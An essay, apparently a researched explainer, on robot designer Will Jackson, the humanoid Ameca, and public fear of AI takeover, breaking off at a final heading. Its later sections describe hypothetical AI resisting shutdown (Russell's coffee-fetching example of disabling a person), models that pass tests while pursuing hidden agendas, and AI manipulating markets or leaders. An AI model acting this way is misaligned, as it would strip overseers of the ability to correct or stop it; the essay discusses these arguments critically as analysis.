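# Will Jackson on robot takeover and public fear of AI

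## Will Jackson, Ameca and the record of his statements

Will Jackson is a British robot designer and the founder of Engineered Arts, a company from Falmouth, Cornwall, that makes humanoid robots for museums, theme parks and trade shows. Its best-known product is Ameca, a grey-faced robot that holds conversations and makes lifelike facial expressions. Videos of Ameca spread across social media in December 2021, and journalists soon began asking Jackson whether people should fear such machines. He mostly thinks they shouldn't. He attributes the fear to films, novelty and the human habit of seeing a mind behind a face, and he would rather people worried about software, weapons and whoever controls them.

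His answers are part of a larger dispute about artificial intelligence (AI), centred on the takeover scenario, in which AI systems gain control over people against their will, with or without robot bodies. People who take this scenario seriously consider it an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. At the end of May 2023, a group of scientists and technology executives declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Ameca was on show at a robotics conference in London the same week, and an Associated Press report in the Taipei Times (2023) covered both.

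The dispute is partly about where the harm would come from. Misuse is harm people cause by deliberately using a technology for bad ends. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended, so the system can do damage even when everyone involved means well. Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing one's own actions, and it does not require feelings.

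### From museum figures to Ameca

Jackson has a degree in 3D design from the University of Brighton. *RoboThespian with Will Jackson* (Vanderkley, 2015) and Engineered Arts' own history, *Small beginnings, endless potential*, both date the company's founding to October 2004. Jackson gave the year as 2005 when he spoke to the journalist Frankie Youd for *Sci-fly*, a February 2022 piece in an airport trade magazine. He may have been thinking of the year the company turned to robots.

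The company began with mixed-media installations for British science centres, many of which included simple mechanical figures that ran on standard industrial controllers. Early in 2005 it took on a "Mechanical Theatre" for the Eden Project, a visitor attraction in Cornwall, in which three figures acted out stories about genetic modification. Jackson's team designed a programmable figure that would also suit the next customer, rather than another one-off set, and called it RoboThespian. By 2015 the clients included NASA's Kennedy Space Centre.

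In 2009 a humanoid went to the Carnegie Science Center in Pittsburgh. LBC's *Humanoid robots best suited for interaction and not chores, says robotics pioneer* (2023) calls it the company's first, though the Eden Project figures came earlier. Jackson described the robot to Bartneck and Allan (2024) in October 2024, in *Humanoidization*, a podcast episode on the economics of humanoids. "That robot was terrible," he said. It had no AI and only replayed recorded material, and it broke down so often that he flew out several times to repair it and finally offered the museum its money back. The museum refused because visitors were travelling miles to see it and coming back with their families.

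When The Engineer visited Falmouth in 2022, Jackson explained that Ameca came about during the pandemic, when orders dried up and he put his idle staff on research and development. He wanted the robot to be "very obviously a robot", with visible mechanics, grey colouring and no suggestion of sex or race. Engineered Arts (2021) announced it on 3 December 2021, ahead of the CES trade show in Las Vegas. The first video drew tens of millions of views by the company's count, and Elon Musk replied to it with "Yikes".

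Engineered Arts had grown to just over 40 people by May 2023 and opened a Californian office that year. In December 2024 it announced that it had restructured as a US company and raised $10 million, bringing its total funding to $16.2 million. It claimed that more than 200 of its robots were deployed worldwide. The same announcement is the latest firm evidence that Jackson was chief executive, and whether he still held the post in 2026 is uncertain. The only evidence of the company's later activity is weak. *Ameca (robot)*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki, mentions a third-generation Ameca at a robotics conference in 2025.

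### How Ameca holds a conversation

Ameca converses through a chain of separate components, starting with cameras and microphones. The Economist's *Humanoid robots are getting close to reality* describes the cameras in its eyes, and Humanoid Index's *Ameca by Engineered Arts*, an unofficial specification, lists the microphones. Software uses the camera image to estimate a person's pose, facial expression and finger positions. Jackson told Youd that a cheap webcam is now enough for this, whereas ten years earlier his team had found it hard to detect a wave. Ameca still had trouble working out who was talking to whom at the time of The Economist's article. "Currently, it's the worst-ever party guest," Jackson said, because the robot butted into every conversation.

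Speech recognition then turns the spoken question into text. A large language model, an AI system trained on a great deal of writing to produce likely continuations, generates a reply. In mid-2023 that model was GPT-3, from the American company OpenAI. Another program converts the reply into speech, and motors move Ameca's face as it speaks. For drawing, the company added the image generator Stable Diffusion. *A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human* (Halpern, 2023) describes one drawing Ameca made on request, a recognisable but rudimentary cat in black marker on a whiteboard.

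BroBible's *Good News! An Advanced Humanoid Robot Promises...* reports the company's explanation that Ameca paused in one video because it was processing speech, generating an answer and turning the text back into sound. The company added that it had scripted none of the answers. Fortune's *No, A.I. robot did not side-eye a question about killing people* (2023) is based mainly on an email in which Jackson said the model accounted for around two seconds of the delay. His team fills the gap by programming Ameca to look up and to the left, a glance that many people took for an eye-roll after a press conference in Geneva.

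The 2022 version had 52 motors, many of them in the face, and Jackson expected the next generation to have nearly twice as many. His staff made about 90 per cent of the parts in Falmouth, because off-the-shelf circuit boards would not fit inside the head. The robot's operating system, Tritium, connects to the cloud, so the company can control and animate an Ameca from anywhere.

Ameca could not walk, and at the launch the company admitted that it had many problems to solve before it could, according to HotHardware's *You'll Freak When You Watch Ameca The Humanoid AI Robot Come To Life*. In 2022 The Engineer saw a pair of robotic legs on a treadmill in the workshop and expected Ameca to have them soon. Two years later Jackson said that his company "wouldn't yet dare" to let a two-legged robot move around among people, because it was too dangerous. In February 2022 his software could recognise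 sign language, but the robot lacked the dexterity to produce it, and carrying a passenger's bags was still too hard. Jackson said then that no motor came anywhere near a human muscle.

### What Jackson thinks humanoids are for

Jackson has built a business on robots that stand still and talk, which he defends as the sensible use of a human shape. He starts with cost. A factory robot is expensive but pays for itself over hundreds of thousands of cars. A humanoid also needs to serve many people, so Jackson would put it where crowds gather, such as a museum, a theme park, or an airport with delayed flights and bored children. He likes to compare the humanoid to C-3PO, the talkative golden robot in *Star Wars* that the scrap dealers struggle to sell because nobody can see what it is for.

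At the London conference in May 2023, Jackson argued against building robots for household chores, which he said are technically very difficult, bring in little money and involve little human contact. A dishwasher does not need arms, because it cleans with powerful jets and water at 90°C, which hands could not bear. Human contact was also the aim of a chess-playing robot his team planned, which would lose most of its games because the fun lies in taking part. He told Halpern that he saw Ameca as "connecting with people on an emotional level".

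By October 2024 several companies were promising humanoid factory workers, and Jackson was scornful. He had watched a crowd get very excited when Tesla's robot Optimus danced on stage. Musk then announced that the robot would move pipes around a factory. Jackson said that anyone who wants to move a pipe should "get a ramp and roll it down".

Halpern sets out a reasonable counterargument to Jackson. People have built their workplaces around human bodies, so a robot with legs and hands could take over a task without anyone rebuilding the site. The American company Agility Robotics was following that logic with Digit, a two-legged robot that carries plastic bins. Agility co-founder Jonathan Hurst told Halpern that it is easy to make a robot look like a person but very hard to make it move like one. Jackson's dishwasher example is convincing for a fixed task that already has its own machine,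 but less so when one robot would have to do many different jobs in a building with stairs and door handles.

His evidence for the demand is mostly his own experience as a seller. The Pittsburgh story is good, and so is his claim that customers almost never return a robot, but he has a commercial interest in both. The case also shows that when he tells people not to be afraid, he usually has in mind a stationary entertainer with a language model.

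### The dated record

Jackson has never published an essay on AI risk that would settle what he thinks. His views come from short interviews, an email and other people's summaries:

- January 2022: he tells BBC Science Focus, in Hughes (2022), *Why do we find human like androids so unsettling?*, that he wanted a machine that responds to smiles and frowns.
- February 2022: he tells Youd that harmful technology would not bother to disguise itself as a human, and that robots have no emotions.
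- March 2022: Science Times' *Should Humans Be Afraid of AI Humanoids?* (2022) reports that he calls AI control of weapons a "terrible idea", sees little danger in humanoids themselves and does no defence work.
- May 2022: he tells The Verge, an American technology site, about angry emails accusing him of building machines that will overthrow humanity.
- May 2023: at the London conference he argues that humanoids are for communication; LBC and the Taipei Times report nothing from him on takeover, even in the week of the extinction statement.
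- July 2023: he writes to Fortune that GPT-3 has "never shown the slightest hint of agency or sentience".
- October 2024: he tells Bartneck and Allan that humanoids are unlikely to take people's jobs, "mainly because of practical reasons".

The Fortune email is the best of these. Jackson wrote it himself, days after the event it explains, and named the model he was writing about. Business Insider's *No, that AI robot didn't side-eye a question* (2023) carried the same explanation. Youd's interview is nearly as good and is the fullest statement of Jackson's views on fear. The website and magazine versions arrange the questions differently but agree almost word for word in the passage on *Terminator*. However, Youd was writing about airports and did not press Jackson on how an AI system without a body might do harm.

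Science Times calls for more caution because its article summarizes two other publications, Science Focus and The Sun, and quotes only one phrase of Jackson's directly, "terrible idea". It also has him saying that "the same AI people think about is not robots", which can hardly be what he said. Still, the article is the only source here for two of his most striking points: that a hostile AI would set off warheads rather than send out humanoids, and that Engineered Arts has no interest in military projects. Both points are plausible given what he told Youd a month earlier, but the wording is not his. The Science Focus report behind the article may be the Hughes interview or a different piece, and The Sun's original is missing from the record.

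The Verge feature is somewhere in between. James Vincent wrote it, and *A Visit to the Human Factory* (Singler, 2022), a blog post by an anthropologist he quotes, dates it to May 2022. *A visit to the human factory* (2022), on the Greek news site Protothema, reprints the feature's opening. Vincent paraphrases Jackson's remark about the emails, then quotes him directly: "Everybody wants to see a humanoid robot." Vincent then describes curiosity, fear and excitement as the company's stock-in-trade. Jackson's commercial interests therefore conflict, because a frightening robot attracts a crowd but a museum has to feel safe putting it next to children.

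Jackson speaks loosely, and it would be unfair to hold him to every word. In January 2022 he said he wanted a machine that "knows you're happy" when you smile. A month later he insisted that a robot that follows a hand with its eyes does not understand what it is looking at. The later remark is his considered view, and most engineers use shorthand like the earlier one when they talk about their machines.

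The dates of Jackson's statements matter more than their wording. When he told Youd that no AI "actually makes creative decisions", his example of robot behaviour was a simple piece of code that directs Ameca's attention to hands. Just over a year later, Ameca was writing verse on request and Jackson was answering questions about GPT-3. The record contains no interview from the launch month, December 2021, and nothing from 2025 or 2026, so it contains no view from Jackson on any language model after GPT-3. His 2024 reassurance about jobs also depended on what humanoids could do at the time. He said that ethics had nothing to do with it, and that if people could replace workers with humanoids, they would already be doing so.

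## Why Jackson thinks people fear robots

Jackson gave his fullest account of the fear to Youd in February 2022, and it combines three explanations that need to be tested separately. The first is the influence of films. He traced the idea of a robot person to Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927) and said that a lot of people now think of *Terminator*. The second is the novelty of the technology. He said television was "the biggest evil of all time" when he was growing up in the 1980s, and TikTok or Facebook has now taken its place. The third is anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human thoughts, feelings or motives to nonhuman things. People who see a robot follow a hand with its eyes imagine a mind behind the movement, and they soon expect the robot to "get upset and kill everyone".

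A month later, Science Times reported Jackson repeating the point about *Terminator*. The article is itself a small example of anthropomorphism, since it reports that Ameca grabbed someone's hand after a developer "interfered with its personal space".

The explanations lead to different predictions. If novelty is the cause, the fear should fade as robots become ordinary. If anthropomorphism is the cause, a robot that moves its face should provoke stronger reactions than one whose face stays still. Films should matter most to people who have few other sources of information about robots.

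### The glance in Geneva

The best-known case of people reading a mind into Ameca happened with Jackson sitting next to it. On 7 July 2023 the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, presented nine humanoid robots to reporters at its AI for Good summit in Geneva. The moderator, Chris Cartwright, said the event was meant to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of robotics (ITU, 2023). A reporter asked Ameca whether it intended to rebel against its creator. Ameca's eyes moved to one side. "I'm not sure why you would think that," it said, adding that its creator had been "nothing but kind to me".

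Within two days, news coverage was focused on Ameca's glance. In *An AI robot gave a side-eye and dodged the question* (2023), Business Insider called the response "snarky" and asked whether a humanoid could make a Freudian slip. International Business Times covered it the same way in *AI Robot Gives A Side-Eye, Snarky Response*. In *Realistic Robot Awkwardly Dodges Question*, Tangermann thought Ameca seemed to be squirming, and joked that its face might have given away its "true intentions".

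Other outlets treated the robots' answers as something like promises, as in The Star's *Robots say they won't steal jobs, rebel against humans* (2023), which is a Reuters report, and DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023). But we can't learn any more about a robot's plans from a sentence that a language model generates on request than from the direction of the robot's eyes.

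Jackson emailed his explanation the following Monday. His team had programmed the glance to cover the model's two-second delay, so that nobody would think Ameca had frozen. He told Fortune that the misreading probably came from the robot's low position. It was a desktop version, and from that height it still seemed to be making eye contact when it looked up.

This account is convincing, and anyone with enough footage could check it, because the same glance should also come before harmless answers. It also makes the reporters look less foolish. Jackson's team chose the gesture because people take it as a sign of thinking, and the reporters did see a state of mind in it, though the wrong one.

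### Films and the stories people tell

An experiment by Martin Maier and colleagues in Germany comes close to testing the explanation from films. According to Science of Intelligence's *Friendly or hostile?*, 60 people, half German speakers and half English speakers, looked at robot faces online while listening to short stories about helpful, neutral or harmful things each robot had done. The faces all had neutral expressions, but people saw the same face as friendlier or more hostile depending on the story.

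In a second experiment, participants memorised the stories and then looked at the faces again while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Harmful stories strengthened an early signal that the brain produces when it perceives a face and a later signal associated with evaluation. A third signal, typical of fast emotional reactions, did not change, unlike with human faces.

So a story can make a blank robot face look hostile, as Jackson's explanation requires. But the participants had heard what that particular robot had done, whereas someone who watched *Terminator* as a teenager knows that it is fiction and that Ameca isn't in it. The experiment makes Jackson's explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that films have this effect.

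Films about evil robots may also be a result of public fear rather than its cause. In *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN*, a July 2025 essay, the film scholar Daniel argues that such films reflect anxieties their audiences already have. HAL 9000, the murderous computer in a 1968 film, reflected unease about the growing sophistication of computers, and the first *Terminator* films drew on Cold War fears of nuclear annihilation and of machines that nobody could switch off. Daniel interprets films and does not measure audiences, so the essay doesn't refute Jackson. But Jackson offers no measurements either, and a film could easily give a specific form to a worry people already had.

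Jackson has also described science fiction as a reason people want robots and other technology. "We tell ourselves stories," he told Bartneck and Allan (2024) in the July podcast episode *The New Humanoids*. He said that people in the street, if asked about the future, will mention flying cars, hoverboards and a robot servant that brings beer from the fridge. Companies then build these things because people dream about them, he said, "not because it's a great business plan". The episode includes a clip of Musk asking who wouldn't want a C-3PO. If the same films make some people want a robot and others dread one, exposure to films can't fully explain the fear.

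### Whether familiarity helps

Jackson's comparison with television implies that people will get used to robots. A rival explanation is that humanoids disturb people because of how they look, however long they have been around. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people warm to machines as they become more humanlike, but feel revulsion when the machines are almost human. He called this dip the uncanny valley. The Next Web (2021) offered it as a possible reason for the fearful reactions to Ameca in the week the first video appeared.

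A brain-imaging study from 2019 is relevant to both ideas. Science News Explores' *This brain region may make lifelike robots creep you out* describes how Fabian Grabenhorst and colleagues showed 21 volunteers in a scanner pictures of people and of robots, from very machine-like to nearly human. Grabenhorst suggests in University of Cambridge's *Scientists identify possible source of the uncanny valley in the brain* that experience could change the response, for instance if a robot kept choosing good presents for someone. That would support Jackson's view, but the study did not show it. A co-author, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten, stressed that the effect was strong in some volunteers and weaker in others, so no single design would suit or scare everybody.

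People in Jackson's own industry also attribute the fear to the robots themselves. In Fortune (2026), a 25-year-old robotics founder argued that most people would not feel comfortable sharing a space with current humanoids, however impressive the engineering. The founder complained that the industry talks far more about speed and battery life than about what happens when a robot freezes in the middle of a conversation. Jackson's team had programmed Ameca's glance to deal with that problem.

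The prediction that fear will fade hasn't been properly tested yet, because people still rarely see humanoids. When one walked down Fifth Avenue in New York on 3 December 2026, five years after Ameca's launch, it "turned heads and raised eyebrows", according to an AFP report in Digital Journal, *Humanoid AI robot seeks to win over skeptical New Yorkers* (2026).

The comparison itself is also flawed, because Jackson picked technologies whose critics he considers wrong. Asbestos and leaded petrol were once new too, and people should have worried about them sooner. We can't tell much about whether a particular complaint is right from the fact that people always complain about new things.

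### Reading a mind into movement

Anthropomorphism has the best experimental support of the three. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (July 2026), Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues had 50 healthy men talk to Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. A hidden operator controlled the robot from a script. Pepper gestured, nodded and made eye contact with half the men, but said the same things while staying still with the others.

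Each man spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* describes two tasks. In one, the men chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for a different one. In the other, they ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change their minds. The first two rounds went smoothly, but in the third, Pepper interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and defended its choices with bad logic.

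Trust fell sharply whether or not the robot moved, and Pepper's influence over the men's choices dropped by more than half. But only the expressive robot's errors raised activity in the prefrontal brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. Levels of oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, also rose, and men with higher levels trusted the expressive robot less. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* that people treat a moving robot's mistake as a social offence and a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction.

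This fits what Jackson says about hands and eyes. However, the researchers measured trust in a robot's advice, not fear of a robot uprising, and brain activity is only indirect evidence of what someone is thinking. The participants were all young men, and they met only one design of robot. The US Air Force's research office paid for the work, and Hasan Ayaz, the senior author, owns a small share of the company that makes the brain sensors. Pepper had also really behaved badly, so its movements changed how the men reacted to a real fault, whereas Jackson is talking about people who imagine a danger that isn't there.

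A machine may not need a face to seem conscious. Wright (2026), in *Finally, a Robot Designed to Make Chatting With Mark Zuckerberg Feel Natural*, an article about that year's Geneva summit, remarks that chatbots, which have no faces, routinely convince people they are conscious. This is a journalist's observation, not a measurement. Jackson's own explanation had broadened by July 2023. He had given Youd the example of a robot that notices hands, but in the email to Fortune he blamed the impression that Ameca "appeared to listen, form an answer, and then speak".

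National Geographic's *The uncanny valley, explained* offers a possible explanation that Jackson doesn't consider. Humanlike machines may unsettle people by challenging the belief that only humans can reason and feel emotion. Someone could feel that unease even while knowing that the robot isn't conscious.

### How much of the fear is about robots

Many fears about AI have little to do with robots. In *Are the robots taking over?*, a review of public perceptions, Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain (2024) find that negative views often concern lost jobs, unfair decisions and misalignment. They also note that some laypeople treat AI and robots as the same thing, so a person who talks about robots taking over may well be worried about software. The review doesn't measure how common each fear is, and because it dates from 2024, it can't show how opinion divides now.

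Reporters in Geneva asked about jobs and regulation, even though the robots were the attraction. When Grace, a medical robot in a nurse's uniform, said it would not replace anyone, its creator Ben Goertzel asked, "You sure about that, Grace?" The room laughed nervously. People can fear for their jobs without seeing a mind in a humanoid robot, or even having met one. Hilliard and colleagues cite an estimate that 24 per cent of clerical tasks are highly exposed to generative AI, compared with 1 to 4 per cent of other tasks.

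Deception and loss of control are also separate worries, and Ameca itself described them well. At the London robotics conference in May 2023, someone asked it for a "nightmare scenario". Its answer was robots "able to control or manipulate humans without their knowledge" and an oppressive society in which people had lost their rights. The scenario included no angry robots or guns. Asked whether this was already a danger, Ameca answered, "Not yet." Since a language model draws on human writing, the answer is evidence only of what people have written about AI.

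Jackson's account therefore explains the jokes about side-eye and the emails accusing him of building humanity's overthrow, but it does much less to explain why someone fears losing a job to a program or being manipulated by one.

### Where a fear comes from and whether it is true

Even if Jackson is right about every cause of the fear, it doesn't follow that the fear is mistaken, because an idea that comes from a film can still be correct. The origin of a belief can show that someone has no good reason for it. Someone who expects a takeover only because of *Terminator* should drop the expectation, though the film is no reason to think AI is safe either. The point about films doesn't apply to people who reached the same worry by studying how AI systems behave.

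Some of the most prominent people worried about AI in 2023 belonged to the second group. Hilliard and colleagues link the story told in films such as *I, Robot* to "mass hysteria". Their evidence is an open letter with almost 34,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, but Fortune reports that AI researchers were among the signatories. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also knew the technology first-hand when he described the bad case as "lights-out for all of us". The review itself quotes AI experts who put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 3 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with a charge of hysteria. Experienced forecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, and the review concludes that the threat is low.

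Jackson told Business Insider that he considers the narrative about AI's dangers damaging and wishes people would pay more attention to how the bots work. That is good advice for anyone who saw sarcasm in a robot's programmed glance, but it doesn't address the warnings of people who build such systems for a living.

### A company that sells lifelike faces

Jackson's critics can also question where his views come from, since he earns his living from the reactions he explains away. Engineered Arts published a video in which a team member asked Ameca about a robot book on the table. Ameca replied that there was no need to worry because "robots will never take over the world". Charles, who reported this for BroBible, pointed out that nobody had mentioned a takeover. The answers were unscripted, but the company had given the model a prompt describing Ameca. In the same video, Ameca said that it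 was "feeling a bit down at the moment". Jackson flatly told Fortune by email that language models have no emotions, yet his company was publicising the kind of remark that leads people to think they do.

Jackson may also have invited the frightening "nightmare scenario" answer by asking the question himself, but reports conflict on who asked it. Al-Sibai (2023), in *Robot With Super Realistic Face Describes AI “Nightmare Scenario”*, writes that the company's chief executive asked both the question and the follow-up, and calls him "Will Johnson". NTD's *Newly Developed Humanoid Robot Warns About AI Creating ‘Oppressive Society’* (2023) attributes the question to a reporter, and Fortune doesn't identify the questioner. Al-Sibai's account is more specific, but the wrong surname is a reason for caution.

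Public fear of AI has since become part of Ameca's stage act. At a Bloomberg technology conference in May 2024, it interrupted an interviewer who was asking whether people should fear it and called itself "a friendly neighborhood robot", according to Quartz. A month later, at a marketing conference in London, it voiced concern about the misuse of AI, which Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Ameca* (2024) reported as a warning from the robot. In October 2025 it reassured another conference audience about their jobs, according to UNLEASH (2025). Jackson dismissed rival companies' factory demonstrations in 2024 as "performative". Ameca's appearances are also performances, though he has always said that his business is entertainment.

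This is a reason to want evidence for Jackson's explanation of fear other than his word, but it doesn't make the explanation wrong, just as a fear isn't wrong merely because it came from a film.

Jackson answers the charge of exploiting lifelike faces by saying that Ameca plainly looks like a robot. At the launch he told Reuters that the team made the face grey because they wanted basic human expression "without putting anything else on top of that" (interview carried in Global News, *Meet Ameca, the remarkable (and not at all creepy) human-like robot*, 2021). He called the human face "a very high bandwidth communication tool". But the company has also made a more lifelike robot, a replica of the YouTuber Tom Scott. The Decoder reports that Engineered Arts scanned Scott's head, stretched an elastic copy of his skin over an Ameca head and implanted the hair strand by strand.

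Ameca's grey face is a fair defence against the charge of passing a machine off as a person, but a weaker one against the charge of encouraging people to see a mind in it, because its expressions do that whatever the colour of its skin. Nobody in Geneva mistook Ameca for a human, but reporters still thought it had rolled its eyes at them.

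## Why Jackson rejects a machine takeover, and how existential-risk arguments answer him

Besides explaining the fear, Jackson has given three reasons for thinking that machines won't take over, all in brief remarks to journalists. He left some of the premises unstated, but with the missing steps filled in, the arguments look like this:

- The body (February and March 2022). An AI that wanted to destroy humanity would use the quickest means it had. Setting off warheads is quicker than sending out humanoids with guns. So it would not send humanoids, and people who fear them fear the wrong thing.
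- Missing intentions (February 2022 to July 2023). A machine would turn on people only if it had emotions, intentions or consciousness. Machines have none of these and do what people program them to do. So they will not turn on people.
- Physical limits (February 2022). A robot could replace a person only if its body were about as capable. No motor comes near a human muscle. So robots are nowhere near replacing people.

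No critic seems to have answered Jackson by name. The researchers who object to this way of thinking were not writing about him, and some published before Ameca existed.

### Warheads instead of humanoids

The warheads argument, known only from a paraphrase in Science Times, fits Jackson's general view of machines. At the London conference in May 2023, he said that engineers don't need a human shape "to do something super human", according to Marshall's report in The Independent (2023). He was talking about dishwashers, which clean plates better than a humanoid robot would. By the same reasoning, a purpose-built machine would presumably also be better than a humanoid robot at killing people.

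Those who worry most about AI agree with Jackson about humanoids. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, is among the best known. In the New York Times, Russell (2019) dismissed the "humanoid robot that becomes conscious and decides to hate humans" as a Hollywood plot. In *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, complains about news stories illustrated with an armed, evil-looking robot, which it says contain three misconceptions, about consciousness, evil and robots.

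But Jackson's argument is reassuring only about humanoid robots. It assumes an AI that wants to destroy humanity and can set off warheads, and anyone who accepts that assumption should be more frightened. Jackson may well have meant it as a pure hypothetical, but then his case against takeover depends on the argument about intentions, which has to give some reason to think that no AI would ever want to destroy humanity.

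A takeover also would not need the warheads. The Future of Life Institute argues that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals could do damage through an internet connection, by outsmarting financial markets or manipulating political leaders. If it needed physical work done, it could pay people or trick them into doing it. A takeover does not have to end in destruction either, since an AI system could gain control over people and leave them alive.

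Bruce Schneier, an American security technologist, says in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that robots deserve concern because they act directly on the physical world and are open to "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker into every device of the same type at once. A warhead does more damage than a humanoid, but thousands of humanoids running the same faulty software would still be a hazard.

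### What Jackson had seen when he denied that machines have intentions

Jackson's denial covers two different technologies. In February 2022 he told Youd that an AI system "takes some data in and it will make an action out", with no thought process in between. His example was Ameca's hand-tracking code. By July 2023 he was defending GPT-3. He wrote to Fortune, "Language models do not have emotions, or intentions either good or bad."

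He made a similar remark in *The world's most advanced robot, Ameca, sees a bright future*, an undated Inquirer Tech article that appears to be from the same period and takes its quotations from elsewhere. "I've never seen any hint of agency," he said, adding that Ameca had "the memory of a goldfish at the moment". When Jackson asked the robot about the scariest moment of its life, it described seeing a ghost in its bedroom as a child. The story shows that a language model's statements about itself are weak evidence about whether it has an inner life. The story doesn't settle whether a model could pursue a goal, because a system that invents a childhood might still be able to plan and carry out a long task.

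Jackson's denial of agency is reasonable as a description of Ameca in 2023. GPT-3 supplied replies to questions, and the robot could do little to act on them. But he qualified the remark about memory with "at the moment", and in the same article he admitted that progress had surprised him. He said that two and a half years earlier he would have guessed that conversations of this quality were five years away. He had reason to be careful about what later models would do, since he had already underestimated the pace once.

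Jackson's claim that robots "just do what they're programmed to do" is harder to assess because it can mean several things. If he meant that robots run their code, he was right, but this is not reassuring because dangerous programs also run their code. If he meant that a programmer wrote each behaviour, he was right about the hand-tracking and the glance in Geneva, but wrong about Ameca's answers, which the language model composed. If he meant that machines do what their makers want, he was wrong, because software bugs can make them do something else.

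In July 2023 Halpern also quoted a much less relaxed roboticist, Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University, who worried about machines that give the right answers in tests while "behind the scenes they're developing their own agenda". He said this sounded like science fiction but unfortunately wasn't. Scheutz was not replying to Jackson, but he raised a possibility that Jackson's email leaves out. A model's polite answers or lack of feelings do not rule out such an agenda.

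### How a machine could do harm without malice

The standard argument for existential risk does not require a machine to have hatred, feelings or a body. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, published within months of Jackson's first interviews, begins with what he calls the standard model of AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds the actions most likely to achieve it. People cannot state everything they care about completely and correctly, so the objective will leave something out. This is a nuisance if the machine is weak, but a machine much more capable than people would pursue the objective effectively even when they tried to stop it, and they could lose control permanently. Russell says there is "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness".

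Russell (2014) had earlier explained mathematically, in *Of myths and moonshine*, why leaving something out of an objective matters so much. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose that a program divides £100 between production and safety checks, and its objective includes only production. It will spend all £100 on production, without any hostility to safety, because each pound spent on checks would leave one less for production.

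Russell's best-known example shows why a machine might resist being switched off. "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a blog post about a debate between Russell and other AI researchers, quotes his version, in which a machine's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the machine off, with probability *p*, and the machine has a button that disables the person. It succeeds with probability 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone, and for certain if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the better choice however small *p* is, even for a machine with no survival instinct.

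The arithmetic is right, but only if pressing the button carries no penalty. If the designers subtract *c* from the machine's reward whenever it disables someone, and the coffee is worth 1, the machine will press only when *p* is greater than *c*. With a 1 per cent chance of being switched off, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to make it leave the person alone. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objected in the debate that nobody able to build a superintelligent machine would be stupid enough to give it such a crude goal without safeguards.

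Russell answers that designers can fix only the problems they think of. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his view that no one can list and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat. He would rather build machines that are unsure what people want and learn it by watching them. Such a machine would let its owner switch it off, because the owner's decision is evidence of what the owner wants.

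Jackson and Russell start from nearly the same observation, that a machine does what people have set it to do, but draw opposite conclusions. They agree that humanoid robots are a distraction and that software deserves the attention. They disagree about whether a machine has to want to hurt people in order to hurt them, and Russell has the better argument here. The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which feels nothing but still has a goal and is dangerous to the people it chases.

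It is much less certain that the harm would be catastrophic. Russell writes that a highly competent machine and imperfect instructions are all it takes "to assure catastrophe", but his examples don't support so strong a claim because they describe a perfect optimiser with one fixed goal. Developers train a language model to predict text and then to produce responses that people or automated checks rate highly, without giving it a single lifelong objective like fetching coffee. The model might pick up goals that its developers didn't intend, but the coffee example doesn't show how often that happens or how firmly a model would hold on to those goals.

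Russell also misjudged how AI would develop. In 2022 he thought it likely that the field would return to systems built from logic and probability, and he called the language models of the day brittle and "often parrot-like". Developers instead built the AI agents of 2026 on successors of those models. This makes his warning more urgent, but it also means the machines differ from the ones in his argument.

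### The sceptics of takeover

The extinction statement of May 2023, coordinated by a non-profit called the Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence that ranks AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". It doesn't describe how extinction would come about, so the signatures don't prove that experts had accepted Russell's argument. Schneier signed it and explained the same week that he did not think AI could wipe out humanity. He had read the sentence as a comparison, and thought that AI deserved about as much effort as future pandemics. He concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

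Schneier also quoted three academics and technologists, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance. If so, they argued, more weight should go to harms that are already happening, such as growing inequality and the use of AI by "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations". Their argument is close to Jackson's position, but it doesn't depend on his claim about intentions.

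The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that people would have plenty of warning. Before any murderous superintelligence, he expects less intelligent machines that are merely belligerent, before those "the really grumpy machines", and before those the annoying ones. Schneier agrees that new dangers would appear early. Brooks is joking about the stages, but his engineering point is serious. Complicated machines go through many flawed versions, and people learn from the flaws. However, Brooks describes machines that gradually become more hostile. Russell's machine is never hostile, and its early versions could be pleasant and useful while they were too weak for their faulty objectives to matter much.

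Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) developed a more detailed case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because organisations adapt slowly. They also doubt that anyone would hand important decisions to a machine that takes instructions too literally, because it would already have failed in less important work. This second argument is a good reply to the coffee machine example, but it is less convincing if a system does well in tests and behaves differently elsewhere, as Scheutz feared, or if companies are too rushed to test properly.

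### The models that entered real systems in 2026

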